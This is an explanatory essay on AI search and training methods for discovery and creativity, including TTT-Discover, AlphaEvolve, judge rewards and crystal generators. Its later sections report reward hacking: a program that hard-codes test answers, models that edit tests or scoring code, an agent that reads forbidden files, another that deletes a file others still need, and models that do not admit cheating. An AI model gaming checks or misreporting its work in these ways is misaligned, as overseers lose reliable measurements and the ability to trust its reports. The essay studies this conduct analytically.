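4. FunSearch discards functions that fail and stores the others. It keeps several separate populations so that one early success doesn't take over, much as quality-diversity archives do.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. The problem is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch generated a function that ranks the points, and a fixed program then added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512. Anyone can confirm that the set is valid by checking every pair of points, but the construction doesn't show whether a cap set of 513 is possible.

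AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the method from single functions to whole programs. A person marks the code that the system may change and supplies a way to score the program. The system builds a prompt from an archive of earlier programs and their scores, Gemini models propose edits, and a computer tests the edited program. The system adds good results to the archive.

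One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce each difference only once. For large n, the lowest possible count of the most common difference approaches a constant times n. Mathematicians had shown that this constant lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

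To lower the upper bound, a method only has to specify what share of the numbers in each interval should go into A. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement that lowered the bound to 0.380924. By October 2026, two other methods had lowered it further, one by training the model during the search and the other by giving the model a memory.

### Training a model on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare a model with fixed weights to a student who keeps guessing without learning from what worked. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains the model on the one problem it has to solve. The goal is a single good answer to that problem, so it doesn't matter if the trained model gets worse at everything else or if most of its attempts fail.

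TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with

log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is an attempt's reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Ignoring a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the advantage of an attempt is

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1.

For four attempts that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives:

| Score | Score minus average | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
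| 1 | −1.5 | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.99 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.81 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +1.58 | +2.80 |

The attempt that scores 3 is above average, so ordinary training would reinforce it. With β = 3, training discourages it almost as strongly as it discourages the worst attempt. A very large β makes training unstable early on, while a small β gives almost no signal once improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point to limit how far one group of attempts can move the model.

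The method also continues from earlier solutions instead of starting over every time. It chooses the solution s with the highest

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is higher when s itself ranks higher. The constant c sets the weight of exploration, which gives rarely expanded solutions another chance. T is the number of expansions so far, and n(s) is the number that started from s or its descendants.

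Each run used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, made 25,600 attempts in 50 training steps, and cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing or replacing them on one task from a competition to write fast programs for graphics chips. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds. All versions had the same number of attempts:

| Version | Fastest program, microseconds |
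|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Fixed β | 1,484 |
| Training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, continuing from earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full training, always starting over | 5,274 |
| Training on the average reward, always starting over | 5,329 |
| Independent attempts by the untrained model | 5,352 |

Continuing from earlier solutions made the largest difference. With that, training on the average reward helped only slightly, but training that favoured the maximum reward produced a program faster than any human entry. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

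On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Its arrangement was asymmetric and had 600 steps, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95. TTT-Discover did worse than AlphaEvolve on a problem about autoconvolution, an operation that combines a function with itself. It reached a bound of 0.9591, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.9610, where higher is better. It also failed to beat the best human program on another graphics-chip task.

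A system can set a record without a new idea. The organisers of the graphics-chip competition judged that TTT-Discover's winning strategy was similar to the best human entries' but better executed. Its code for the Erdős problem combined well-known optimisation techniques. The results are new to history, as Boden's H-creativity requires, but most of the methods are familiar. A reward for the maximum favours an unusual approach only if that approach scores higher.

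Attempts can become more varied without the best one improving. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) modified TTT-Discover to keep its attempts varied and tested the change with a smaller model. On the Erdős problem, the measured variety rose from 0.67 to 1.62 bits, but the best score was slightly lower than without the change.

### Whether the weights need to change

In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the training with written notes. Their method, Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), uses two kinds of notes. One lists practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error. The other describes ideas that raised a score, so that the model can adapt them to other programs. The model writes the notes itself and later receives them in its prompts, while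 its weights stay fixed.

Using gpt-oss-120b, TTME lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380862. The results on this problem so far are:

| Method | Upper bound | Weights change during the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | – |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | No |
| 25,600 independent attempts with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | No |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | Yes |
| TTME | 0.380862 | No |

Some of the progress may come from the models rather than the search methods, since 25,600 independent attempts beat AlphaEvolve, which used older Gemini models. All the improvements since the best human result total about 3% of the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

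TTME also beat the published scores for training on the other four mathematical tasks in the comparison. It needed 83% to 85% less computation and about half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not rerun the training, and some of the differences are very small. Still, the results weaken the claim that a model has to absorb new ideas into its weights. Notes may be enough when the model already knows the relevant techniques and mostly needs to learn which ones work on a given problem. A problem that requires a skill the model lacks would be a better test of training.

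The length of training also matters. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied plain GRPO to individual programming problems and got the best results after one or two steps, after which the model became too concentrated on a few solutions. The paper attributes the difference from TTT-Discover's 50 steps to its own tasks, where even mediocre attempts earn partial rewards and progress soon levels off. But it also used only 320 attempts and a different training objective, which may explain part of the difference.

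### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, where professionals rarely played at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

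AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from a large collection of games. It then played against versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no bonus for novelty, and used the resulting games to learn how likely a position was to lead to a win. During a match, its search first explored moves that a human would probably choose, but shifted toward others if they led to better positions. The search could therefore select a move to which its model of human play assigned a very low probability.

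AlphaGo had also learned from human games, so move 37 didn't come from the reward for winning alone. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100 games to 0, which makes it hard to argue that the unexpected play depended on human examples.

AlphaGo's developers also encountered a form of diversity collapse. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that self-play made the move-choosing network a stronger player on its own, but the search worked better with the earlier network that imitated humans. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Even a system that rewards only winning may therefore need a varied source of candidates.

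TTT-Discover chooses starting points with a rule from the same family of search methods that Go programs use, but it uses the best result where they use an average. The difference makes sense because a Go opponent will avoid the one line of play that would make a bad move succeed. A mathematician has no opponent, so one lucky line of search is enough.

Three conditions made AlphaGo's success possible. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the reward matches the goal. Trials need no physical experiments, so a computer can play millions of games. And in self-play the opponent improves along with the player, so wins never become so common that they stop being informative, as correct answers do when a model has mastered a fixed set of problems.

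FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover can test solutions easily and score them exactly, but they have no opponent. The record to beat partly fills that role, since it rises with each success. A new record is worth less when the score only stands in for the real goal. For example, TTT-Discover also set a record for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, but Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights. TTT-Discover also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues think the most important next step is to extend it to right-or-wrong rewards and to problems that no program can check.

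## Rewarding value where no exact test exists

A few tasks that people call creative have a checkable outcome, such as giving clues in the word game Codenames, but most do not. People disagree about which stories and designs are good, a hypothesis may take years to confirm, and the only sure way to find out whether a research plan works is to carry it out. To reward creativity in these tasks, a trainer needs a substitute for an exact test, and the model will learn whatever that substitute rewards.

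### Why graders may favour the familiar

Franceschelli and Musolesi cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people who were not poetry experts preferred AI-generated poems to human ones. Ernest Davis replied that ChatGPT's poetry is "incompetent and banal". Both the finding and his judgment could be right if non-experts like poems that are easy to follow. A reward based on non-experts' preferences would then teach a model to write conventional poems.

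Franceschelli and Musolesi also cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's judgements, tends to make its outputs less diverse. This could be because graders prefer typical text, but the finding doesn't prove that, since a right-or-wrong reward also reduces diversity. To separate the effect of graders' preferences from the effect of reward training itself, researchers have to compare ratings of typical and unusual texts of equal quality.

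Even a slight preference for typical text among graders would matter. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, from the reward r for drifting away from the original model. The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model writes a conventional story 70% of the time and an equally good unusual one 30% of the time, and graders give the conventional story 0.1 more. With β = 0.05, the odds of the conventional story grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up writing it 94.5% of the time.

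Graders can also have good reasons to favour familiar ideas. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Walsh, 2025) notes that chemists expect compounds that resemble known ones to be stable more often. A grader who marks down every unfamiliar research plan may likewise be right most of the time, but will never reward the unfamiliar plans that are good.

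### A judge model with a checklist

The most flexible substitute is a language model that grades each output against written criteria. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, used one to reward associative thinking, the linking of ideas that seem unrelated. They treat each link in a text as a small idea. A story might compare a lighthouse to a metronome and grief to a tide table, for example. The judge scores such links on four measures from psychological tests of divergent thinking:

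- Novelty is how unusual the links are.
- Fluency is the number of different links.
- Flexibility is the range of subjects they draw on, here music and shipping.
- Elaboration is how fully the text develops them.

The reward combines the four scores. People annotated 50 samples, and the researchers revised the judge's checklists until its scores matched human judgement better. They then trained three open models for 100 rounds and compared each with its untrained version on about 5,000 storytelling tasks, over 18,000 programming tasks and 500 chart-making tasks:

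| Task | Phi-3.5-instruct | DeepSeek-distill-7B | Phi-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | +9.8% | +12.1% | +13.4% |
| Charts | +8.7% | +9.5% | +10.2% |
| Programming | −1.5% | +8.3% | +7.2% |

Language models also graded the stories and charts. For stories, Singh and colleagues used an evaluator released with the benchmark, so a different model may have set the reward. But two language models can favor the same kinds of writing, and Singh and colleagues raise the problem of circularity. Only the programming tasks had an independent check, because running tests determined their score. Those tasks showed the smallest gains, and one model got worse. A second set of programming figures in the paper differs by up to 0.9 points but shows the same pattern.

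The comparison also lacks a model trained for as long on a different reward, so the gains may not be specific to associative thinking. In a sample of stories, the correlation between the reward and human ratings of creativity was between 0.75 and 0.80. This agreement is fairly strong, but it may not hold once a model has been trained heavily to raise the judge's scores. Scoring fluency and elaboration rewards adding material, so a story crammed with metaphors could outscore one built on a single good idea.

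### Scoring value and originality by probability

Franceschelli and Musolesi avoid a checklist by calculating value and originality from a language model's own probabilities. For a request x and an answer y, their context-based score, CoVO, is

λᵥ × log p(x | y) − λₒ × log p(y | x).

The first term measures value by the probability the model assigns to the request, given the answer. A poem that is recognisably sad and about the sea makes the request "write a sad poem about the sea" likely. The second term measures originality by how improbable the answer was, given the request. The weights λᵥ and λₒ set how much each term counts.

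In practice, both terms are averages per token. With both weights at 1, natural logarithms and invented probabilities, four answers to the request for a sea poem might score as follows:

| Answer | Request given answer, per token | Answer given request, per token | Value | Originality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock poem about waves and tears | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Poem in the form of a tide table | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
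| Random words | 0.02 | 0.05 | −3.91 | 3.00 | −0.92 |
| The request repeated, then random words | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 3.91 | 3.81 |

The score ranks the first three answers sensibly, but it ranks the last one highest. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that a model might raise its score through undesirable strategies without becoming more original or more useful.

Averaging over tokens largely prevents the score from simply rewarding improbable text. If the score used exact total probabilities and equal weights, it would be log p(x | y) − log p(y | x), which equals log p(x) − log p(y) by Bayes' theorem. The best answer to every request would then be the least probable text, whether or not it was relevant. Averaging helps because requests are usually shorter than answers, so each request token gets more weight. With a 10-token request and a 200-token answer, each request token counts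 twenty times as much as each answer token.

Franceschelli and Musolesi first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write poems in a given style and tone. For combinations missing from the training prompts, training with the plain score raised the share of poems with the right number of lines from 33% to 53%. But the longest passage copied from a collection of existing poems grew from 8 tokens to 41. Models trained with two versions of the score that put the two terms on a common scale copied much less, but only 40% and 60% of their poems were free of garbled text, compared with 100% before training.

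In mathematics, the plain score raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.96% to 78.97%, or about 13 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 33.55% to 33.38%. Measures of how much the solutions differed from one another barely changed. The score takes little compute and needs no human ratings, but using it as a reward has so far brought little benefit.

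### Rewarding new crystals

In some sciences, a simulator can estimate value. In July, Sputnik Arabic (2026) reported on a system that proposes crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, in *Researchers Develop Generative AI Capable of Designing New Crystals*. Park and Walsh published the underlying research as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The figures below are from the preprint.

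Their model, Chemeleon2, first learned from a large database of crystal structures. It then generated structures in groups with the same number of atoms, and GRPO reinforced those with the highest combined reward for:

- Stability, measured by the energy per atom that the crystal could release by separating into the most stable known alternatives. This quantity is called the energy above the hull, and zero means that no known alternative is more stable.
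- Creativity, which is 1 for a structure that differs from both the known materials and the rest of the batch, 0 for one that does neither, and in between for the others.
- Diversity, measured by how much a structure helps the batch cover the range of known materials. A structure unlike anything known gets little credit, so this term also keeps the search near familiar chemistry.

The usual summary measure, mSUN, is the share of generated structures that are metastable, unique and novel. Metastable here means less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull, a common rule of thumb for what a laboratory might be able to make. Unique means different from the other generated structures, and novel means absent from the reference database. In samples of 10,000 structures, the results were:

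| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metastable | 51.2% | 72.1% |
| Unique | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| mSUN | 15.9% | 61.3% |

Novelty rose to 97.5% from either 62.3% or 70.8% (the preprint gives both starting values). The best competing model, MatterGen, had an mSUN of 41.0%. When Park and Walsh used a smaller database, mSUN rose only from 7.6% to 26.0%, close to MatterGen's 24.5%.

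Without the diversity term, the model kept producing almost the same chemical composition with slightly different atom positions. These structures still counted as unique and novel, much as a reworded use of the quadratic formula counts as new when a measure compares wording.

The reward and the evaluation both used a machine-learned approximation of the forces between atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical calculation, is more reliable, but *CrystalGym* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly avoided using it as feedback in training because it takes so much computation. Park and Walsh compared the two methods on 1,000 structures and found errors below 0.10 electronvolts per atom in the metastable range. But an error near that limit would be as large as the whole metastable range, so the approximation may place some structures on the wrong side of the threshold.

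### When the score rises and quality doesn't

A reward model, judge or simulator is usually most accurate on outputs like those its designers tested it on. Training searches for whatever scores highest, including rare outputs that the scorer badly overrates. The measured score can then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Suppose a model writes stories with a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 8, and a judge scores them correctly. One story in a thousand, however, flatters the judge and scores 10, although its true quality is 2. If the trainer keeps the highest-scoring of n stories, the averages are:

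| Stories to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 100 stories gives a better story than picking one at random, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 gives a worse one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more common.

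Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, describe how this happened with crystals. They trained another generator, OMatG, with GRPO and had to repair the reward repeatedly:

1. At first, lower energy always earned more. The model turned to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds whose energies the simulator wrongly put far below the hull.
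2. The researchers stopped rewarding energies below the hull. The model moved to combinations of elements with few known alternatives, where almost anything looks stable.
3. They excluded structures with fewer than 12 such alternatives from the update, so these earned neither reward nor penalty. The model then produced more and more of them, mostly by packing atoms of a single element, such as magnesium, in a different pattern.
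4. They gave every single-element structure the lowest reward, and these structures almost disappeared.

A repacked metal passes every test in mSUN, though nobody would call it a new material. The next table shows how much of each model's mSUN score came from structures with at least 12 known alternatives, calculated from the counts that Prakash and colleagues report. Each model generated 2,500 structures:

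| Model | mSUN | Single-element share of mSUN structures | mSUN with at least 12 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMatG before training | 13.4% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Trained without step 4 | 37.6% | 53.5% | 13.7% |
| Trained with the final reward | 45.5% | 0.4% | 34.8% |
| Park and Walsh's model | 36.6% | 1.0% | 33.7% |

Without the last repair, the headline score nearly tripled, but the well-supported part rose by only about three points. With all the repairs, most of the improvement was well supported. The final model leads the version of Park and Walsh's model trained on the smaller database by 8.9 points, but by only about one point when only well-supported structures count.

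The creativity term's contribution also looks smaller on this count. Adding the term raised the number of mSUN structures from 982 to 1,138, but about 129 of the 156 extra structures had fewer than 12 known alternatives. These structures may well be stable, but there is too little reference data to tell.

A reward for stability needs to be combined with a reward or training that favours novelty. When Prakash and colleagues picked the most stable 2,500 of nearly 48,000 structures from the untrained model, only 11.5% of the valid ones were novel, and mSUN fell to 7.7%.

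### What a laboratory would still have to show

Prakash and colleagues used DFT calculations to check 67 stability claims about structures with enough known alternatives, and confirmed 63 of them, including 20 of 22 from the final model. For 21 structures with fewer known alternatives, DFT gave similar energies but couldn't show whether they were stable, because nobody had calculated the missing alternatives.

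Even a correct calculation doesn't show that anyone can make the material. Sputnik Arabic's report points out that stability also depends on temperature, pressure and how quickly the atoms rearrange. Chemists would have to find a realistic way to make the crystal, make it, measure its properties, and check that its atoms are arranged as predicted. According to the report, the system sometimes presented a known disordered mixture, in which different elements share the same positions at random, as a new ordered compound.

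The useful property also needs its own test. Park and Walsh trained a version of their model to propose crystals with a band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct) of about 3 electronvolts. Of 512 structures, 82 met the mSUN criteria and had a calculated band gap between 2.7 and 3.3 electronvolts, though a calculated band gap is only a prediction.

The company Discovered Materials tests language models on the search for new chip materials in its *Material Discovery Bench*. The results suggest that many candidates may drop out before synthesis. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 materials per run that passed the computational checks, but only one of its materials had a plausible synthesis route, and none of the other six models' materials did. The company says it is still trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

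### Comparisons, panels and human checks

Trainers can make a judge harder to exploit by having it compare outputs instead of scoring each one separately. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a project to train a Qwen model to write programs that paint watercolour flowers. The first reward combined nine signals. It kept rising, but the paintings didn't seem to improve, and the model settled on a flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. Five of the signals came from judge models meant to assess different qualities, such as technique and depth, but their scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.95.

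Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images by hand and built a pool of 581 references from them. A judge compared each painting with two references drawn at random from the pool, and its share of wins made up 60% of the new reward. Changing the references makes it harder for the model to succeed by learning to beat one particular picture. The new run reached the old reward plateau three times as fast and went beyond it.

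That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of 0.65 means something different under each scoring system, and Narreddi changed several other parts of the reward at the same time. The evidence that the first reward failed (the examples of flat flowers) is stronger than the evidence that the second succeeded (the reward curves). The references also build one person's taste into the reward, so an original painting that this person would dislike may lose every comparison.

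Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If m judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

times that of a single judge. Five judges with independent errors cut the variance by 80%. With a correlation of 0.9, they cut it by only 8%. Narreddi measured correlations between scores, which could be high simply because all the judges recognised good work, but five scores that nearly always agree still add little information.

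The repacked metals show how a panel can fail. The benchmark that accepted them required at least two of three different simulators to classify a structure as metastable. This test could fail even if the simulators calculated the energies correctly, because all three compared the structures with too few alternatives and no part of the test excluded single elements.

Periodic human grading is the most direct way to detect over-optimisation. Every few hundred updates, people could compare new outputs with earlier ones without knowing which is which. If the judge's score has risen but people no longer prefer the new outputs, the trainer can stop training or retrain the judge on the disputed cases. Singh and colleagues and Narreddi both collected human ratings to set up their rewards, but neither tested whether repeated grading during training keeps a judge's scores in line with human preferences.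 The DFT checks on crystals come closer to such a test, since no reward had used DFT.

Small checks catch only large failures. With 50 comparisons, for example, the margin of error on a preference near 50% is about 14 percentage points either way. Human graders may also share the judge's bias toward familiar work, in which case their agreement with the judge is weak evidence of originality.

### Rewards that arrive years later

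A trainer might prefer to reward a scientific idea based on what happens afterward, such as whether other researchers replicate or cite the result, but useful evidence can take decades to appear. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely overlooked it until 1900.

The delay is especially awkward for reinforcement learning because each update depends on the results of the last. If each of TTT-Discover's 50 updates had to wait three years for citations, one run would take 150 years. A trainer could score many ideas at once, but the scores would arrive after the model that produced the ideas had fallen out of use. The whistle that marked Hou's movements bridged a delay of seconds, but no equivalent signal marks the step in a research plan that will matter three years later.

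Outcomes are also missing for most ideas. To score a GRPO group of eight rival research plans, a trainer would need eight similarly skilled teams to carry them out. Funders and researchers choose which plans to pursue, and they may pass over the most unusual ones. An idea that nobody tried would then get the same reward as one that failed.

Citations and replications measure different things. A paper can attract citations because its authors are famous, its field is large or its mistake is notorious. Successful replication is better evidence that a result is true, but it doesn't show that the result is interesting. A failed replication may mean that the idea was wrong or that the second team made an error.

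To avoid waiting to see whether new ideas succeed, a trainer could use historical records to teach a model to predict the later success of old papers from their text, then use its predictions to reward new ideas. The predictor would have to work without information from after each paper's publication, which is difficult if its training data includes later textbooks. It would also be another learned judge, trained on the ideas that earlier scientists chose to pursue, and a model rewarded by it could learn to imitate the style of successful papers.

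## When the unexpected solution is an exploit

A trainer can reward the wrong thing even when her test is exact. Suppose she asks a model for programs that solve quadratic equations, and her verifier runs each program on five equations. Most of the programs use the quadratic formula. One uses factoring, looking for two whole numbers with the right sum and product. Another contains a table of the five test equations and their answers, because the model could read the folder where the tests were. All the programs pass, and the last two are equally rare, so a reward for correct and unusual programs scores them the same. But the factoring program does some of what the trainer wanted, while the table is an exploit, because it earns the reward and defeats her purpose.

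### What separates an exploit from a discovery

The usual test for an exploit is the designer's intent. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as convergence on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". The trainer intended neither the table nor factoring. She intended programs that work on equations in general, and the table would have failed a verifier that captured that purpose exactly.

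Another way to identify an exploit is to look at how the model reached its solution. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it breaks a stated rule or takes a shortcut outside the bounds of the task. A computer can check many such limits, for example by recording whether the model opened the folder of tests, but it can check only the limits that somebody thought of. Fuchs and colleagues, who trained players to find weaknesses in a hockey game, remark that exploits vary so much that they are hard to define in advance, which is also true of good new ideas.

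A second test is often more revealing. On fifty new equations, the table fails at once. The factoring program also fails if one of them is x² − 2x − 1 = 0, because no two whole numbers have a sum of 2 and a product of −1. That failure matters only if the trainer wanted a method for all quadratics, not just those with whole-number roots. She can build the second test and the stated limits into the reward, but to choose the right test she still has to know what she wanted.

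A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an exploit. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein. The model found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then read the file. Other cases are less clear. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The AISI found that some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the step containing the exploit.

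### Two surprises from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs and simulated creatures did something unexpected. In one, Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a large stock of gaits, so that it could switch gaits if it broke a leg. One cell in the algorithm's grid was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers assumed that this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it. In the simulation, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

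The gait met the requirement in a way nobody had intended. It also served the archive's purpose, because a robot with broken feet could use it. If the robot had needed to carry a camera on its back, the gait would not have worked, and the designers might well have called it an exploit.

The other case comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random changes. An organism that performed certain calculations got more processing time, so it could copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, without this advantage interfering. He set the system to pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

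Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

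The behaviour came from random changes, not from any intent to deceive, and it survived because it passed the test, much as GRPO reinforces whatever passes the verifier. Ofria's second test was better than his first but still not good enough. The last one worked because it measured speed in the environment he cared about, where an organism gained nothing by being slow.

### How a bonus for rarity multiplies an exploit

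Uniqueness-Aware RL multiplies each attempt's advantage by 1/f, where f is the size of its strategy cluster. In an example with eight attempts at the programming task, five pass with the formula, one passes with the answer table, and two fail, each with a different method. GRPO gives each of the six passing programs an advantage of +0.58. The weighting cuts each formula program's advantage to +0.12 but leaves the answer table's at +0.58. The exploit therefore gets as much weight as all five formula programs combined.

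This happens only if the verifier passes the exploit, the judge classifies it as a separate strategy, and at least one attempt fails. If no attempt fails, every advantage is zero. The factor of five assumes the strongest weighting, an exponent of 1 on f. With an exponent of 0.5, the factor is about 2.2. Failures also count toward cluster size, so if the two failed programs had used the formula, the factor would be seven rather than five.

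The balance changes as exploits spread. In each of these groups, six attempts pass and two fail by methods of their own:

| Formula programs | Exploits | Advantage of each formula program | Advantage of each exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +0.12 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 3 of one kind | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 5 of one kind | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| 1 | 5 of different kinds | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The weighting helps an exploit most when the model has just found it. Once the exploit is more common than the formula, the weighting favours the formula. But the last row shows that this protection depends on the exploits being alike. A model could store the answers, edit the tests or make the program exit before the tests finish, and a judge could reasonably count each of these as a separate strategy.

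The other rules for rewarding rarity also favour a lone exploit, but by very different amounts. In the first group, Darling gives each formula program +0.04 and the exploit +0.61. ExTra, with bonuses of 0.05 for the formula and 0.30 for the exploit, gives +0.63 and +0.88, so the formula keeps most of its reinforcement.

This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and the mathematics experiments with novelty bonuses could hardly test it, because a model that submits only a final answer has few ways to fool the verifier. The closest evidence comes from Prakash and colleagues' work on crystals, where rewarding creativity mostly added structures whose stability nobody could judge.

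In the hockey game, the aim was to find many exploits. A trainer whose verifier has six weaknesses could end up with a similar collection without wanting it. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that game testers start the list of excluded strategies with ones they already know, including exploits the studio can't fix, so that players get no reward for them. Trainers can take the same precaution, but it doesn't exclude unknown exploits, which a reward for novelty is best at finding.

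### How often language models cheat

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has documented many exploits by language models. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. In one task, a model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found the correct output that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step that the timing relied on, so it would look like a breakthrough to anyone who judged it by running time alone.

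By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unreliable. This measurement, a model's time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The low figure presumably counts exploits as failures and the high one as successes. METR doesn't regard either as a reliable measure of ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's scorer rather than to steal the answers.

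Several benchmarks now measure how often models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechCrunch reported figures from it on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

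CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, places bait such as a ready-made solution within the model's reach and doesn't expressly forbid using it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers shortcuts in longer tasks, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. The results span almost the whole possible range:

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
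| CheatBench | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a version of DeepSeek-R1) |

The tests covered different models, so the table can't rank them, but some of the gap must come from what each test counts. CheatBench has the strictest definition of cheating. An engineer who finds an earlier solution in a shared folder and reuses it has often done the sensible thing, and a model that never did so would be less resourceful. Cheating rates also depend on the kind of task. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of tasks such as writing reports.

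Greater ability doesn't seem to cause the cheating. The AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each. All five cheated, but the stronger models were no more likely to do so, and the institute attributes the differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers trained the models. When asked afterward, models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

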